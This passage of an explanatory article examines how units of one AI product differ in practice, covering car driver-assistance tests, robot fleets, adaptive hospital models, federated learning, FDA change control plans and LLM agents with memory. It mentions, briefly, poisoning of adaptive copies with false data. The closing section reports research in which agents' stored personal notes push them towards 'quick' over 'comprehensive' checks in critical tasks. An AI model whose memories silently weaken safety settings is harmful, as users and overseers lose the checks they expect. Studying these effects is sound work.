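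In the highway test, the driver let Autopilot drive at 70 miles an hour. When it prompted the driver to put a hand on the wheel, the driver moved the wheel slightly and let go again. The researchers counted each such cycle as a failure if the car drove unsafely, for example by veering onto the rumble strip. The other three tests took place on a closed track. In the lane-shift test, seven traffic cones blocked the lane, and a yellow line directed the car out of it. In the lane-departure test, the driver switched on cruise control and nudged the wheel so that the car drifted towards the edge of the road, where it should have sounded an alarm and steered back. In the curve test, the lane markings ended before two sharp bends, and the driver ignored every prompt to take over.

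| Test and outcome | Car 1 | Car 2 | Car 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway: failures | 0 of 62 cycles | 7 of 23 cycles | 0 of 64 cycles |
| Lane shift: avoided all the cones | 10 of 10 runs | 0 of 10 runs | 10 of 10 runs |
| Lane departure: neither alarm nor steering | 3 of 10 runs | 6 of 10 runs | 5 of 8 runs |
| Curve: first alert about 120 feet into the bends | 0 runs | 5 runs | 0 runs |
| Curve: first alert about 670 feet in | 9 runs | 0 runs | 6 runs |
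| Curve: first alert about 1,250 feet in | 1 run | 5 runs | 4 runs |

Car 2 has fewer highway cycles because the driver left Autopilot off for the rest of a run after a failure, which happened in seven of its ten runs.

The lane-shift test shows how misleading testing a single unit can be. A tester with only Car 1 would have seen ten successes out of ten, and one with only Car 2 would have seen ten failures. More runs would have made both testers more confident, but they would still have disagreed. Each car was less consistent in warning the driver. Car 1 sounded an alarm in six runs, Car 2 in three and Car 3 in seven, and chance could easily produce differences of that size.

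In the lane-departure test, most of the variation was within each car. Each of the three cars sometimes sounded an alarm and steered, sometimes only sounded an alarm, and sometimes did nothing. The cars did nothing in half of the 28 valid runs. The differences between the cars were again small enough to be due to chance.

The curve test gave both the most consistent and some of the least consistent results. All thirty runs ended in a safe stop. The second alert came about ten seconds after the first, and the third about five seconds after that, as Tesla specified, except in one run where Car 2 skipped the second. But where the first alert appeared varied by more than a thousand feet. Tesla specified an alert within 0.4 seconds of losing the lane markings, but in ten runs the car drove through the bends for about 24 seconds before giving one.

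The cars' averages do not show this pattern. The average first alert came 737 feet into the bends for Car 1, 686 feet for Car 2 and 896 feet for Car 3. Car 2's average is close to the middle group of alerts, although none of its own alerts were in that group. The standard deviation of the three averages is about 109 feet, but variation between runs would produce about 127 feet even if the cars were identical. The averages therefore give no evidence that the cars differ, but there is evidence of a difference in where the alerts clustered.

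### Why Car 2 may have behaved differently

The three cars had the same name and model year but different configurations. They ran three software versions during the study, and the report's main text and appendix are inconsistent about which car ran which version. According to the main text, Car 2 had the newest version throughout. Car 2 also had all-wheel drive and a newer computer chip, which Tesla sold for "full self-driving". The other two cars had two-wheel drive and the standard chip.

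The researchers also tested the cars on different days, so differences in light could be mistaken for differences between cars. In the five curve runs where Car 2 gave an early alert, the sky was brighter on average than in the other runs, and the sun was at a different angle. The statistical evidence that brightness had an effect was marginal.

Car 2's owner had not used Autopilot with the new software, which had arrived the evening before testing began. He said he had seen similar trouble under earlier versions in the first hour or two after fast charging. The researchers had fast-charged the car just before the highway test and about an hour before the track tests. If the owner was right, the new software was not the only cause. But this is one person's recollection, and nobody tested the effect of charging. Car 2 also seemed to improve slightly over its highway runs, which suggests that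 the runs were not independent.

The study shows that results from one car can badly misrepresent how others sold under the same name behave. It leaves open whether cars with the same hardware and software differ, because it didn't compare any under the same conditions. Cars 1 and 3, which had the most similar hardware, mostly behaved alike. To find the cause of the differences, a tester could put Car 2's software on Car 1, or alternate runs between several identically configured cars on the same day.

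The study also can't show how common cars like Car 2 are. If one car in a random sample of three behaves badly, the 95 percent confidence interval for the share of such cars runs from about 1 to 91 percent.

Bauchwitz and Cummings argue that the variation between Model 3s matters whatever its cause, because certification doesn't take it into account. They reviewed test protocols from US, European and South Korean bodies, and none addressed how to sample cars so that the results would hold for others of the same model.

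### Later tests of cars and robots

The same group found another odd car in a later study, *ADAS Vision Risk Assessment* (Cummings, Bauchwitz and Kang, 2022). They rented three 2021 cars of each of two unnamed models. On a test track, they drove each car at 40 miles an hour towards an inflatable pedestrian that crossed its path. They timed the crossing so that the pedestrian would just get clear even if the car didn't brake.

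None of the three model A cars detected the pedestrian in any of their 120 runs. The three model B cars displayed the pedestrian in all but one of their 123 runs, but B1 and B2 braked in nearly every run and B3 in only a little over half. The table gives the average distance to the pedestrian when it first appeared on the car's display.

| Lane markings | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 193 feet | 201 feet | 104 feet |
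| Degraded | 224 feet | 204 feet | 134 feet |

B3 displayed the pedestrian 80 to 90 feet later than the other two, about a second and a half of driving at that speed. A tester who had rented only B1 and B2 would have thought the model consistent. The study doesn't establish why, but in discussing their highway results, Cummings and colleagues suggest that one or more of the cameras may have been out of calibration.

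All of Model A's cars failed the pedestrian test, so their results did not vary. Low variation between units shows that one unit's results are a good guide to the others', but it does not show that any unit performs well.

In both studies, a timer probably controlled some of the most consistent behaviour. Requests to hold the wheel came an average of 34 to 35 seconds apart in all three model B cars, and the Teslas' takeover alerts were similarly regular. The large differences appeared in tasks that depended on the cameras, such as detecting a lane or a pedestrian. So a tester who finds that two units match on an easily timed function should still compare their performance on camera-based tasks.

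Researchers can control robots more closely than rented cars. Duckiebots are small, cheap, camera-guided robots that drive around a model town. In 2020, researchers ran the same lane-following program nine times on one Duckiebot. Its average deviation in position had a standard deviation of only 1.3 centimetres, according to *Accessible Interfaces for the Development and Deployment of Robotic Platforms* (2023). Three runs on each of three robots varied more. In *Integrated Benchmarking and Design for Reproducible and Accessible Evaluation of Robotic Agents*, Tani, Daniele and colleagues (2020) still describe the variation between robots as low. They recommend routinely testing on several robots because wear makes it impossible to keep using a single one.

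*Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) has much more data, but from only two test robots. Both were two-armed AgiBot G2s that had taken no part in training. The researchers tested 54 policies across five tasks, running each policy 60 times on each robot. The widest gap was on a task that included plugging in a phone charger, where one policy succeeded in 43 of 60 runs on one robot and 28 of 60 on the other. Identical robots would differ that much in about one comparison in 200, so the chance of at least one such gap among 54 comparisons is about one in four.

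Only four of the 54 gaps are significant at the usual 5 percent level, and chance alone would produce two or three, so the two robots behaved much alike. The direction of the difference also changed under another policy for the charger task, where the robot that had done worse succeeded 54 times and the other 45. If that reversal is real, neither robot was better under every policy, and u_i depends on the policy as well as the machine.

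Two robots may not show how much performance varies across a fleet. In one training run, 96 robots shared a policy that researchers updated as training went on. Some robots succeeded in most of their attempts, and others failed in most of theirs. Six of the 96 had hardware faults that day.

The differences also matter for training. A policy trained on human demonstrations to assemble a stool succeeded in 76 of 120 runs on the two test robots. Further training with human corrections on a single robot reduced its successes to 2 of 120, while the same kind of training on eight robots raised them to 96. The researchers suspect that the single-robot policy adapted too closely to one robot's surroundings and one operator's habits. But eight robots also collected more data than one, so variety may not explain the whole improvement.

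### One policy at several sites

Laboratories can share the work of testing many units. *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) compared seven policies at seven universities that all used the same robot platform, with one type of arm, gripper and wrist camera. The policies ran on remote servers, so each policy's software was the same at every site.

For each comparison, a tester set up a scene, chose a task and ran two policies one after the other from closely matched starting positions, without knowing which was which. The tester then reported which had done better, and a central server combined 612 of these judgements into a ranking. To check the ranking, testers also ran the other five policies on each task, which gave 4,284 runs in total. The paired comparisons matched the ranking from all these runs more closely than a conventional test with 17 fixed tasks and 44 runs per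 policy did. However, this check favoured the paired method, because the full set of runs used the same tasks and robots as the pairs.

Running both policies on the same robot removes much of the between-unit variation from the comparison. If a weak gripper harms both policies equally, u_i is the same in both results and cancels when the tester subtracts one from the other. This helps researchers find the better policy, but it doesn't show a buyer of many robots how much one policy's success varies from robot to robot. That variation is also hard to estimate from each site's individual scores, because the sites differed in their tasks, scenes and testers as well as their robots. Atreya and colleagues acknowledge that their design makes it hard to vary one condition at a time.

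*Contact-Anchored Policies* (2026) comes closer to testing one policy across different groups. The developers sent the same trained policy, with instructions, to three outside groups, whose results broadly matched their own. This agreement is encouraging, but the robots were of different types, so it doesn't measure variation between units of one product.

Another way to reduce the confusion is to use the same tester throughout. For *Benchmarking Real-World Robotic Manipulation through Stochastic Challenges* (2026), one researcher rebuilt the same randomly generated scenes in laboratories in two countries. The laboratories had different robots with different software, but a maker could use the same method to compare two units of one product.

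### More units or more runs

A tester who can afford thirty runs has to decide how many units to divide them among. If the tester picks m units at random from the fleet and runs each n times, the variance of the estimated fleet average is

s_u²/m + s_r²/(mn)

The first term comes from the choice of units and the second from the variation between runs. Adding runs on the same units shrinks only the second term, while adding units shrinks both. In the table, the variance between runs, s_r², is 1 in both columns.

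| How the thirty runs are divided | Variance if s_u² = 1 | Variance if s_u² = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 runs on 1 unit | 1.03 | 0.043 |
| 10 runs on each of 3 units | 0.37 | 0.037 |
| 3 runs on each of 10 units | 0.13 | 0.034 |
| 1 run on each of 30 units | 0.07 | 0.034 |

If units differ from each other as much as repeated runs on one unit do, thirty runs on a single unit give only about as much information about the product as two runs on separate units, and even a million would give no more than two. If units hardly differ, it matters little how the runs are divided among them, and the tester can use whichever unit is convenient.

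The Tesla lane-shift test is an extreme case, because each car did the same thing every time. The cars avoided the cones in 20 of 30 runs, or 67 percent. If the runs were independent, the margin of error would be about 17 percentage points. But one run per car would have given the same information, so the sample is effectively three cars, two of which avoided the cones. That result is consistent with anywhere from about 9 to 99 percent of such cars avoiding them.

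A survey also called *Physical AI* (2026) calculates that distinguishing success rates of 60 and 70 percent takes about 356 independent trials per policy. Runs that share a robot, a site or an operator may not be independent, so the number needed can be higher. The survey adds that when results differ mainly between sites, testing at more sites may be more useful than repeating training with more random seeds.

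One run per unit gives the best estimate of the average, but it can't separate the variance between units (s_u²) from the variance between runs of the same unit (s_r²). If three of thirty drones fail their only flight, the tester doesn't know whether those three are faulty or every drone fails one flight in ten. Two runs on each of fifteen units would start to show whether failures repeat on the same units, but would raise the variance of the estimated average from 0.07 to 0.10 when s_u² and s_r² are both 1.

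Units also cost money. If adding a unit to the test costs c_u and each run costs c_r, the best number of runs per unit is

n = √((c_u/c_r) × (s_r²/s_u²))

For example, if renting a car costs as much as 16 runs and the two variances are equal, the tester should do four runs per car. A budget equal to 60 runs would then pay for three cars with four runs each, giving a variance of 0.42. Spending it all on one car would allow 44 runs but give a variance of 1.02.

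The formula assumes that the units are a random sample of the fleet. If the maker hand-picks the units, testing more of them won't remove the bias. Even if customers knew the exact fleet average, they would still be uncertain about their own units. If the drones' failure rates follow a bell curve around 6.6 percent with a standard deviation of 2 points, about one drone in twenty will have a rate below 2.7 percent or above 10.5 percent.

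### Pooling data across a fleet

The operator of a fleet in service has some data on every unit but often little on any one. The operator can analyse each unit separately (*no pooling*) or treat all the data as if they came from one unit (*complete pooling*). *Active learning for regression in engineering populations* (2024) warns that separate models can be unreliable for units with little data, while a single model for all units generalises poorly.

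*Partial pooling* is a compromise between the two. As *On the hierarchical Bayesian modelling of frequency response functions* (2023) explains, some parameters can vary from unit to unit, but the model links them through a distribution that it learns from the whole population. In the simplest version, the estimate for one unit is a weighted average:

estimate = w × unit's own average + (1 − w) × fleet average

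w = s_u²/(s_u² + s_r²/n)

The weight w increases with the number of runs on the unit and with the variation between units. Suppose the harbour drones fail on 6.6 percent of flights on average, with a standard deviation between drones of 2 points, and one drone fails on 6 of its first 50 flights, or 12 percent. The variance between its flights is about 0.066 × 0.934 = 0.062, so w is about 0.25 and the drone's estimated failure rate is 7.9 percent. Most of its excess over the average is probably bad luck. If its observed rate were still 12 percent after 1,000 flights, w would be 0.87 and the estimate would rise to 11.3 percent.

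Engineers already use such models for machines in service. *Meta-models for transfer learning in source localisation* (2023) notes that even wind turbines of the same specification produce different amounts of power at a given wind speed, partly because of their local surroundings. *Inter-turbine Modelling of Wind-Farm Power using Multi-task Learning* (2025) adds maintenance and damage as possible causes. It also cites studies of helicopter blades and turbine foundations in which sharing data between structures reduced the uncertainty for those with few measurements.

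A pooled model can mislead if it assumes the wrong kind of variation. In the delivery company's fleet C, 190 drones failed on 1 percent of flights and 10 failed on 21 percent. If a drone from this fleet fails on 2 of its first 10 flights, the weighted average puts its failure rate at about 11 percent, which no drone in the fleet has. A model that allows for two groups gives about a 79 percent chance that the drone is one of the ten with the higher failure rate.

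## Copies that go on learning in service

Pooling a fleet's records, as in the last example, assumes that each drone has a fixed failure rate, which more data will estimate more precisely. If a system keeps learning, its failure rate can change while the operator is still collecting data. Suppose a hospital's diagnostic program handles 50 patients a day and adjusts its parameters every night. Each version handles only 50 patients, so by the 3/n rule, even a day without failures rules out only failure rates above about 6 percent for that version. To combine results from many days, the hospital must assume that a night's learning changes the program little, and that assumption is in doubt.

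### Change over time and differences between copies

*Diachronic and synchronic variation in the performance of adaptive machine learning systems* (Hatherley and Sparrow, 2023) distinguishes two effects of learning in service. *Diachronic evolution* is change in a system over time, so the same scan can get one answer in January and another in June. *Synchronic variation* is difference between copies at the same time, so the same scan can get different answers at two hospitals on the same day. In the notation used for the drones, the fleet average μ and each unit's deviation u_i now both depend on time. A monthly retest of one copy would reveal a change that all the copies share, but not that the copies had come to differ from one another.

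They argue that because hospitals differ in their patients, procedures, staff habits, computer systems and rules for collecting data, a copy that learns from its own hospital's records learns from different data than the other copies do. Even small differences in the data can strongly affect what a model learns. The copies gradually diverge until they produce different outputs from the same inputs. A regulator who approved one product would then have to monitor every copy of it, which would be expensive for everyone involved. A larger fleet is also more likely to include a copy that fails so badly that people lose confidence in all of them. If each copy had a 1 percent chance a year of going badly wrong, independently of the others, a fleet of 200 would have an 87 percent chance of at least one such failure in a year.

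Hatherley and Sparrow illustrate what a copy might learn with a program for predicting deaths from pneumonia. It picked up a true but misleading correlation in its training data and classed patients with asthma as low risk. The developer of a locked program has a chance to find such an error before release, but an adaptive copy could acquire one afterwards, at a single hospital. An attacker who feeds false data to an adaptive copy can also corrupt all its later answers, whereas an attack on a locked system affects only individual answers.

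Doctors who work at two hospitals would have to judge how far to trust each hospital's copy. Patients might need to know the risks of the copy used in their treatment, and the maker may be unable to tell them. Hatherley and Sparrow acknowledge that doctors already cope with different equipment and changing treatments, but think learning systems may change too fast for them.

This argument is about what would happen, and it includes no measurements of copies in use. It holds only if each copy learns at least partly from local data and the data from different sites change the copies in different ways.

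### How two copies drift apart

Suppose two hospitals use copies of a program that predicts whether a discharged patient will soon return. Let w be the weight the program gives to living alone, which starts at 0 in both copies. At hospital A, patients who live alone return more often than others, and the best value of w is +1. At hospital B, nurses visit everyone who lives alone, so these patients return less often than others, and the best value is −1.

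Take a copy's error to be half the squared distance between its w and the local optimum. The slope of the error is then w − 1 at hospital A and w + 1 at hospital B. Each learning step moves w downhill by 0.1 times the slope:

hospital A: w ← w − 0.1 × (w − 1)

hospital B: w ← w − 0.1 × (w + 1)

Each step closes a tenth of the remaining distance. After k steps, hospital A's copy is at 1 − 0.9^k and hospital B's is at −(1 − 0.9^k), so the gap between them is 2 × (1 − 0.9^k). The gap is 1.30 after 10 steps and 1.99 after 50. For the same patient who lives alone, one copy raises the predicted risk and the other lowers it.

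Both hospitals could truthfully report an improvement, because each copy's error on its own patients has fallen from 0.5 to almost zero. But the error of hospital A's copy on hospital B's patients has risen from 0.5 to nearly 2. The average of the two weights has stayed at 0, so a maker who tracked only that average would see no change.

Learning in service can also bring copies together. In this example,

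gap after k steps = 0.9^k × starting gap + (1 − 0.9^k) × gap between the local optima

If the two hospitals had the same optimum, copies that started out different would converge. Neural networks are less predictable, and two of them, like the hundred BERT models, might reach different solutions even at very similar hospitals.

### Averaging the copies

*Federated learning* lets sites share what their copies learn without sharing their data. In its most common form, *federated averaging*, a server sends out a model, each site trains a copy for some steps, and the server averages the copies and sends the average back. If the two hospitals do this every 10 steps, the gap between their copies never exceeds 1.30, but each averaging step resets both copies to w = 0, which suits neither hospital.

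Hatherley and Sparrow say that federated learning could eliminate synchronic variation. This works only if the hospitals use the averaged version for patients and train their local copies in the background. If they use the copies that are still training, a patient seen just before an averaging round may get a different answer from a patient seen just after.

Averaging has a further problem when errors grow faster at one site than at the other. Suppose errors at hospital A are three times as large for the same distance from the optimum. The average error is then lowest at w = 0.5, closer to hospital A's optimum. If the server averages after every step, w settles at 0.5. If it averages after every 10 steps, w settles at about 0.20, and after every 50 steps, close to 0. With so many steps between rounds, each copy nearly reaches its own optimum, so the server in effect averages the optima without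 accounting for how fast errors grow at each site.

In *SCAFFOLD*, Karimireddy, Kale and colleagues (2019) call this pull towards local optima *client drift*. They prove that it can make federated averaging slower than ordinary training, even if every site takes part in every round and uses all its data. Smaller steps reduce the drift but also slow the learning.

The remedy, also called SCAFFOLD, gives each site a running estimate of its own slope, c_i, and gives the server their average, c. In each local step, the site replaces its slope g_i with g_i − c_i + c. At w = 0.5 in the example, the slope is −1.5 at hospital A and +1.5 at hospital B, and the average is 0. The corrected slope is therefore 0 at both hospitals, and both copies stay at 0.5.

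According to *Scaffold with Stochastic Gradients* (2025), the ideal correction makes all sites converge towards the same optimum. This is a better compromise, but some sites may still do worse. In the example, moving from 0.20 to 0.5 lowers the average error from 0.84 to 0.75 but raises hospital B's error from 0.72 to 1.13. Hospital B's copy could have reached zero error by learning on its own.

The same arithmetic applies to a single copy that changes sites. If a copy takes 50 steps at hospital A and then 50 at hospital B, it ends at about −0.99. Its error on hospital A's patients, again with errors counted equally, rises from almost zero to nearly 2. Researchers call this *catastrophic forgetting*. It can also happen at a single site, for example if a hospital sees mostly flu patients all winter and its program gets worse at everything else.

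### Monitoring and retraining a learning system

An early attempt to make such learning safe came from the US Navy, which wanted automatic tracking on the decks of carriers and assault ships. *Assurance for Deployed Continual Learning Systems* (Goodman, O'Shea and colleagues, 2023) tested a prototype on small images of rotated digits rather than on deck tracking. One of the prototype's networks, trained on digits turned by up to 10 degrees, recognised every digit turned by 10 to 20 degrees but only 22 percent of those turned by 90 to 120.

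The prototype keeps two sets of parameters for each network, one in reserve and one that goes on learning. The learning set can replace the reserve set only if it meets the performance standards and the reserve set either fails them or does worse. The prototype can also require a human supervisor to approve the change. A monitor uses a fixed test set to check for forgetting.

Images that arrive in service have no correct labels, so the monitor cannot measure accuracy on them directly. Instead it uses how confident the networks are and how closely an image resembles their training data, among other measures. These tracked accuracy fairly well with the digits. But the system also adds images to its training data when it has labelled them confidently, so it can train on its own mistakes, especially if it is as overconfident as the Air Force's target-recognition program.

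Retraining kept the networks useful well beyond their original range when the rotation changed slowly, but made little difference when it changed quickly. Goodman and colleagues averaged only three runs in each case. They also give the fast change as 10 degrees per time step and the slow one as 5 to 20, which is puzzling. The experiment shows that such a system can work on a toy problem, but it doesn't establish how fast a change it could follow on a ship.

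A monitor that predicts when a robot is about to fail can also keep learning. *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (2026) tests such monitors. One that kept adjusting its final stage ranked failures better than a frozen one on four of five simulated test suites, and on recordings of real robot arms after an unannounced change of task or policy version. No monitor was best on every suite. The advantage was barely distinguishable from chance on the main suite, and there was no clear difference with a policy that the researchers had trained further. If each robot's monitor learns separately, the maker can't assume that an alarm means the same thing on every robot.

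### Robots that learn in the field

Singh, Pancholi and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Field-Adaptive Models (CFAMs) for Post-Deployment Physical AI*, argue that robots in mines, disaster zones and battlefields must learn on board because they may have no connection to a data centre, have little training data, and face new situations from the first day. In their proposed design, the main network's parameters stay frozen and the robot adds to a memory of skills. If it succeeds while unsure and near the edge of what a stored skill covers, it stores that attempt as a new starting point. It later merges similar entries and deletes unused ones to save space. This is still learning in service, and copies can diverge through their memories much as they could through changes to their parameters.

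The researchers compared this design with LoRA, a common method that trains a small set of added parameters. Each system learned in five simulated environments, one after another. The table shows the change in success rate, in percentage points, in each new environment and in the earlier ones.

| Environment | CFAM, new | CFAM, earlier | LoRA, new | LoRA, earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +14.2 | – | +16.8 | – |
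| 2 | +12.8 | −0.3 | +14.1 | −4.7 |
| 3 | +11.5 | −0.5 | +11.3 | −8.9 |
| 4 | +13.1 | −0.4 | +9.2 | −13.6 |
| 5 | +12.4 | −0.6 | +7.8 | −18.2 |

LoRA learned more at first, but by the fifth environment it was losing more on old tasks than it gained on new ones. A tester who checked only the newest environment would have seen a gain every time. Storing new skills separately largely prevented this forgetting, at least over five related simulated environments.

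The results on physical machines are harder to interpret. The paper's headline figure is a rise in the success rate of individual skills from 74.0 to 87.9 percent, but the success rate on whole tasks, averaged over five types of machine, rose only from 65.8 to 68.0 percent. Singh and colleagues warn that these are different measurements, and the smaller gain is the relevant one for a buyer who needs completed tasks. Two conventional policies that learned through LoRA from the same field experience got worse on all five types of machine, by about 5.5 points on average.

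Even these comparisons are uncertain, because the paper is inconsistent about where the later scores come from. According to its table captions, the scores before and after learning come from the same held-out test, but according to its description of the procedure, nobody retested the physical machines on it. If the later scores come from the harder field conditions instead, part of the LoRA policies' decline reflects those conditions. The experiments also measure only how machines change over time, not how machines of one type differ from one another after learning in different places.

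In the AgiBot experiments described earlier, the policy trained further on a single robot almost always failed on two others, though it may well have improved at its own station. Copying it to the whole fleet would have caused widespread failures.

### Lock, share or learn locally

The maker of a learning product can lock it against further learning, have all copies share what they learn, or let each copy learn locally within declared limits.

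Locking keeps the tested version in service. *Embodied Foundation Models at the Edge* (2026), a survey of AI models that run on robots, describes how sensors, motors and surroundings still change while the model stays mostly fixed. The model's predictions may then still agree with each other but not with the robot's physical state.

Learning can correct for such changes, but it may also hide them. A robot that learns to compensate for a worn gripper gives its owner less warning that the gripper is about to fail. *Physical AI* treats learning from operation "without concealing hardware drift" as part of running robots at scale.

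The two hospitals illustrate the choices. Suppose the city cuts its home-care budget, and the best value of w rises by 2 at both hospitals, to +3 at A and +1 at B. Errors count equally at both.

| Choice | w at hospital A | w at hospital B | Error at A | Error at B | Gap between copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lock both at the original value | 0 | 0 | 4.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Share all learning | 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
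| Learn locally, within 0.5 of the shared value | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 1 |
| Learn locally without limits | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Locking keeps the copies identical, but they do badly at hospital A after the change. Sharing corrects for what the hospitals have in common. A limited amount of local learning then removes three quarters of the remaining error while allowing only half the full gap between copies. The error depends on the square of the distance from the local optimum, so the first steps towards it help most.

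In a real network, a small change in the parameters can greatly change some answers, so the maker would do better to limit changes in the output instead. For example, it could require every copy to match the shared version's answers on at least 95 percent of a fixed set of cases.

The amount of retesting also depends on the choice. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026) holds that a change to any safety-relevant component creates a new unit that needs assessment. If 200 copies each update nightly on their own data, they create 73,000 new units a year. Shared nightly updates would create 365, and a locked product would create none until its next release.

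### When one model costs local patients

The main objection to uniformity is that a model meant for everyone may work badly for some patients. Hatherley and Sparrow quote a warning by Futoma and colleagues that the demand for generality can produce "mediocre or poor performance at many sites". Diseases, symptoms and side effects occur at different rates in different groups, so a single model may be ideal only for the largest group, or for none.

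Suppose hospital A has nine tenths of the patients, and the optima are again +1 and −1. Shared learning then settles at w = 0.8. Hospital A's error falls from 0.5 to 0.02, while hospital B's rises from 0.5 to 1.62. Hospital B would have been better off if no copy had learned anything. Hatherley and Sparrow are therefore right to call the decision to prevent synchronic variation an ethical and political one.

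But a local copy has less data to learn from. Suppose the program estimates how often patients return, and the shared estimate is 15 percent. If hospital B's true rate is 18 percent, its own records will on average give a better estimate once it has more than about 164 patients. If its true rate is 16 percent, it needs more than about 1,340. So local learning makes most sense for large hospitals that differ a lot from the rest, while small ones usually do better with a compromise like the partial pooling described for drones.

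Local learning can be unfair too. Hatherley and Sparrow note that some copies may acquire worse biases than others, or stop improving while the rest continue, leaving their patients with a product that is in effect obsolete. A hospital's copy also adapts to the majority of that hospital's patients, so a small group may fare no better under it than under a national model.

A maker can often reduce the conflict by giving the model more information. The two hospitals need different values of w only because the program has no data on the nurses' visits. If it had that data for each patient, one set of parameters could raise the predicted risk for people who live alone without visits and lower it for those who get them. The objection is strongest where sites differ for reasons that nobody has identified or recorded.

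Sharing may also be impractical. Hatherley and Sparrow point out that federated learning requires common data formats and computing equipment that many hospitals can't afford. An implanted device would have to send out what it has learned and receive updates, which creates privacy and hacking risks. They conclude that in an important set of cases, users will have to accept synchronic variation or do without adaptive systems.

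### The FDA's change control plans

US regulators permit learning within declared limits. A *predetermined change control plan* (PCCP) lets the maker of a medical device get approval for future changes along with the device. The idea appeared in the FDA's 2019 discussion paper, and Congress wrote it into law in December 2022. According to National Law Review's *FDA Final Guidance on PCCP* (2025), the agency issued guidance for AI devices on December 4, 2024, and a final version on August 18, 2025. Healthcare Dive reported in December 2024 that the AI devices then on the market were still locked.

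The current version, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), recommends that manufacturers describe the planned changes and the methods for developing, testing and introducing them, and assess their effects. The guidance is not binding, but the law behind it exempts changes that follow an authorised plan from the usual new application. For 2026, the agency planned to finalise separate guidance on change control plans for medical devices in general and to work on evaluating performance in real use, according to Hogan Lovells' *AI as health care*.

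FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) describes how a maker can update a model. The maker lists a small number of specific changes and sets pass marks for each in advance. It then retrains the model and tests it on data kept out of training. If the new version fails and the maker can't resolve the problem, it records the failure and doesn't release that version.

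The tests compare each new version with both the original device and the last modified version. Comparing it only with the last version could miss a slow decline, since ten updates that each lost one point of accuracy would lose ten points in total.

Even an improvement can fall outside a plan. In one of the FDA's hypothetical examples, a maker retrains a program that sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable, and finds that the program can now predict instability. The maker must submit a new application before advertising this, because the plan didn't cover prediction.

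In the 2024 text, the FDA also says it will consider plans for devices that update themselves, and suggests that makers set boundaries on the automatic changes. Such plans are an awkward fit for continuous learning, because a maker can list its planned improvements but not everything that a copy will learn from future patients. Oversight therefore depends largely on the boundaries and on monitoring, which the FDA mostly expects makers to do themselves. Hatherley and Sparrow had criticised the agency's earlier proposal for suggesting that makers do this monitoring.

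A maker's plan must state whether a change will be global (the same on all devices) or local, and which local conditions justify a local change. The labelling should describe site-specific changes. In another invented example, a maker retrains software that recommends ventilator settings so that it works better at particular sites for patients with a certain condition. The maker tests the new version against patient outcomes as planned, installs it only at those sites, and explains the change in the labelling. It would have needed a new application if it had used a different standard for the correct answers from the one in its plan.

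However, the recommended comparisons check a device only against its own original and previous versions. This controls change over time, but two local versions can both pass and still disagree with each other on many cases, as equally accurate siblings can. A maker could measure this by giving every local version the same fixed set of cases and counting the disagreements. Because local tuning is meant to produce some disagreement, the plan would have to state in advance how much is acceptable and for which patients.

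## Agents that share a model but not a memory

The field robots described earlier kept their main network frozen and stored new skills in a separate memory. Similarly, many AI agents built on language models keep the model frozen, but each agent accumulates notes about its user, records of past tasks, reusable scripts and old conversations. Two agents on one model can therefore come to behave differently without any of the training that made the hospitals' copies differ.

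### How a stored note changes an action

Suppose a company gives each of its 200 employees an assistant that runs on the same locked model. One employee tells her assistant that she skims novels because she hates waiting for the plot. The remark can affect a later task in four steps.

1. The assistant summarises the conversation in a note, such as "prefers quick results", and saves it.
2. Weeks later, the employee asks it to merge a new product catalogue into the shop's live one. The assistant's software looks for stored notes that resemble the request and retrieves a few. Some products skip the search and include every note.
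3. The software puts the notes into the model's input, next to its standing instructions, the descriptions of its tools and the request.
4. The model writes the command for the merging tool piece by piece. When it reaches the setting for checks, it computes a score for each possible value, and the note raises the score of "quick" relative to "comprehensive".

The catalogue example is adapted from Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, who write the model's input as

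x = [S ‖ M ‖ T ‖ q]

The model draws the tool's settings from a probability distribution that depends on its input, which consists of the standing instructions, the memory, the tool description and the request, joined into one text. A colleague's assistant may have the same instructions, tool description and request, but its memory is different, so its distribution can be different too.

If the setting has only two values and "comprehensive" scores higher than "quick" by d, the chance of "quick" is 1/(1 + e^d). An invented lead of d = 3 gives 4.7 percent. If the note cuts the lead to 0.4, the chance rises to 40 percent. The note changes no parameters, so an inspector who compared the two assistants' models would find them identical.

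Tests of a new assistant measure the model with an empty memory, but the memory is no longer empty once the assistant saves its first note. The company could keep its assistants alike by deleting their memories, but this would make them less useful. The survey *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) cites a benchmark of linked tasks on which agents with an active memory completed over 80 percent, while agents with only a long input window completed roughly 45 percent.

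Notes can also change after the agent has saved them. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (Lam, Li and colleagues, 2026), a conceptual paper without measurements, describes how an agent that keeps summarising its own notes may gradually distort them. For example, "hates waiting for the plot" could become "wants everything fast".

### Personal preferences in professional tasks

Dabas and colleagues tested whether memories from private life affect work where they should not matter. Each memory showed one of five traits, such as impatience, thrift or comfort with risk. The tasks came from seven fields, including healthcare, finance and law. The study used three scenarios for each of the 35 combinations of trait and field, 105 in total.

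The researchers ran every scenario five times with no memories, five times with neutral ones and five times with biased ones. They measured the share of critical settings that changed from the value chosen without memories to a worse one. Across eight models, this share was 5 to 12 percent with neutral memories and 38 to 83 percent with biased ones. The neutral memories are a control, because some settings would change between runs anyway.

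These rates do not apply to ordinary use. A language model wrote the scenarios and revised them over up to four attempts to make the effect on one target model, GPT-5.2, as large as possible. Dabas and colleagues call the result a worst-case test of susceptibility and do not estimate how often such memories cause problems in practice. There are also newer versions of the commercial models they tested.

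The effect depended only partly on this tailoring. When the researchers paired each scenario with memories written for a different scenario, which had the same trait but no shared keywords, 85 percent of the effect remained in Gemini 3.1 Pro and 41 percent in GPT-5.4. The effect also persisted when three common memory programs selected what to store and retrieve. These programs often dropped the personal context and saved a preference as a general rule.

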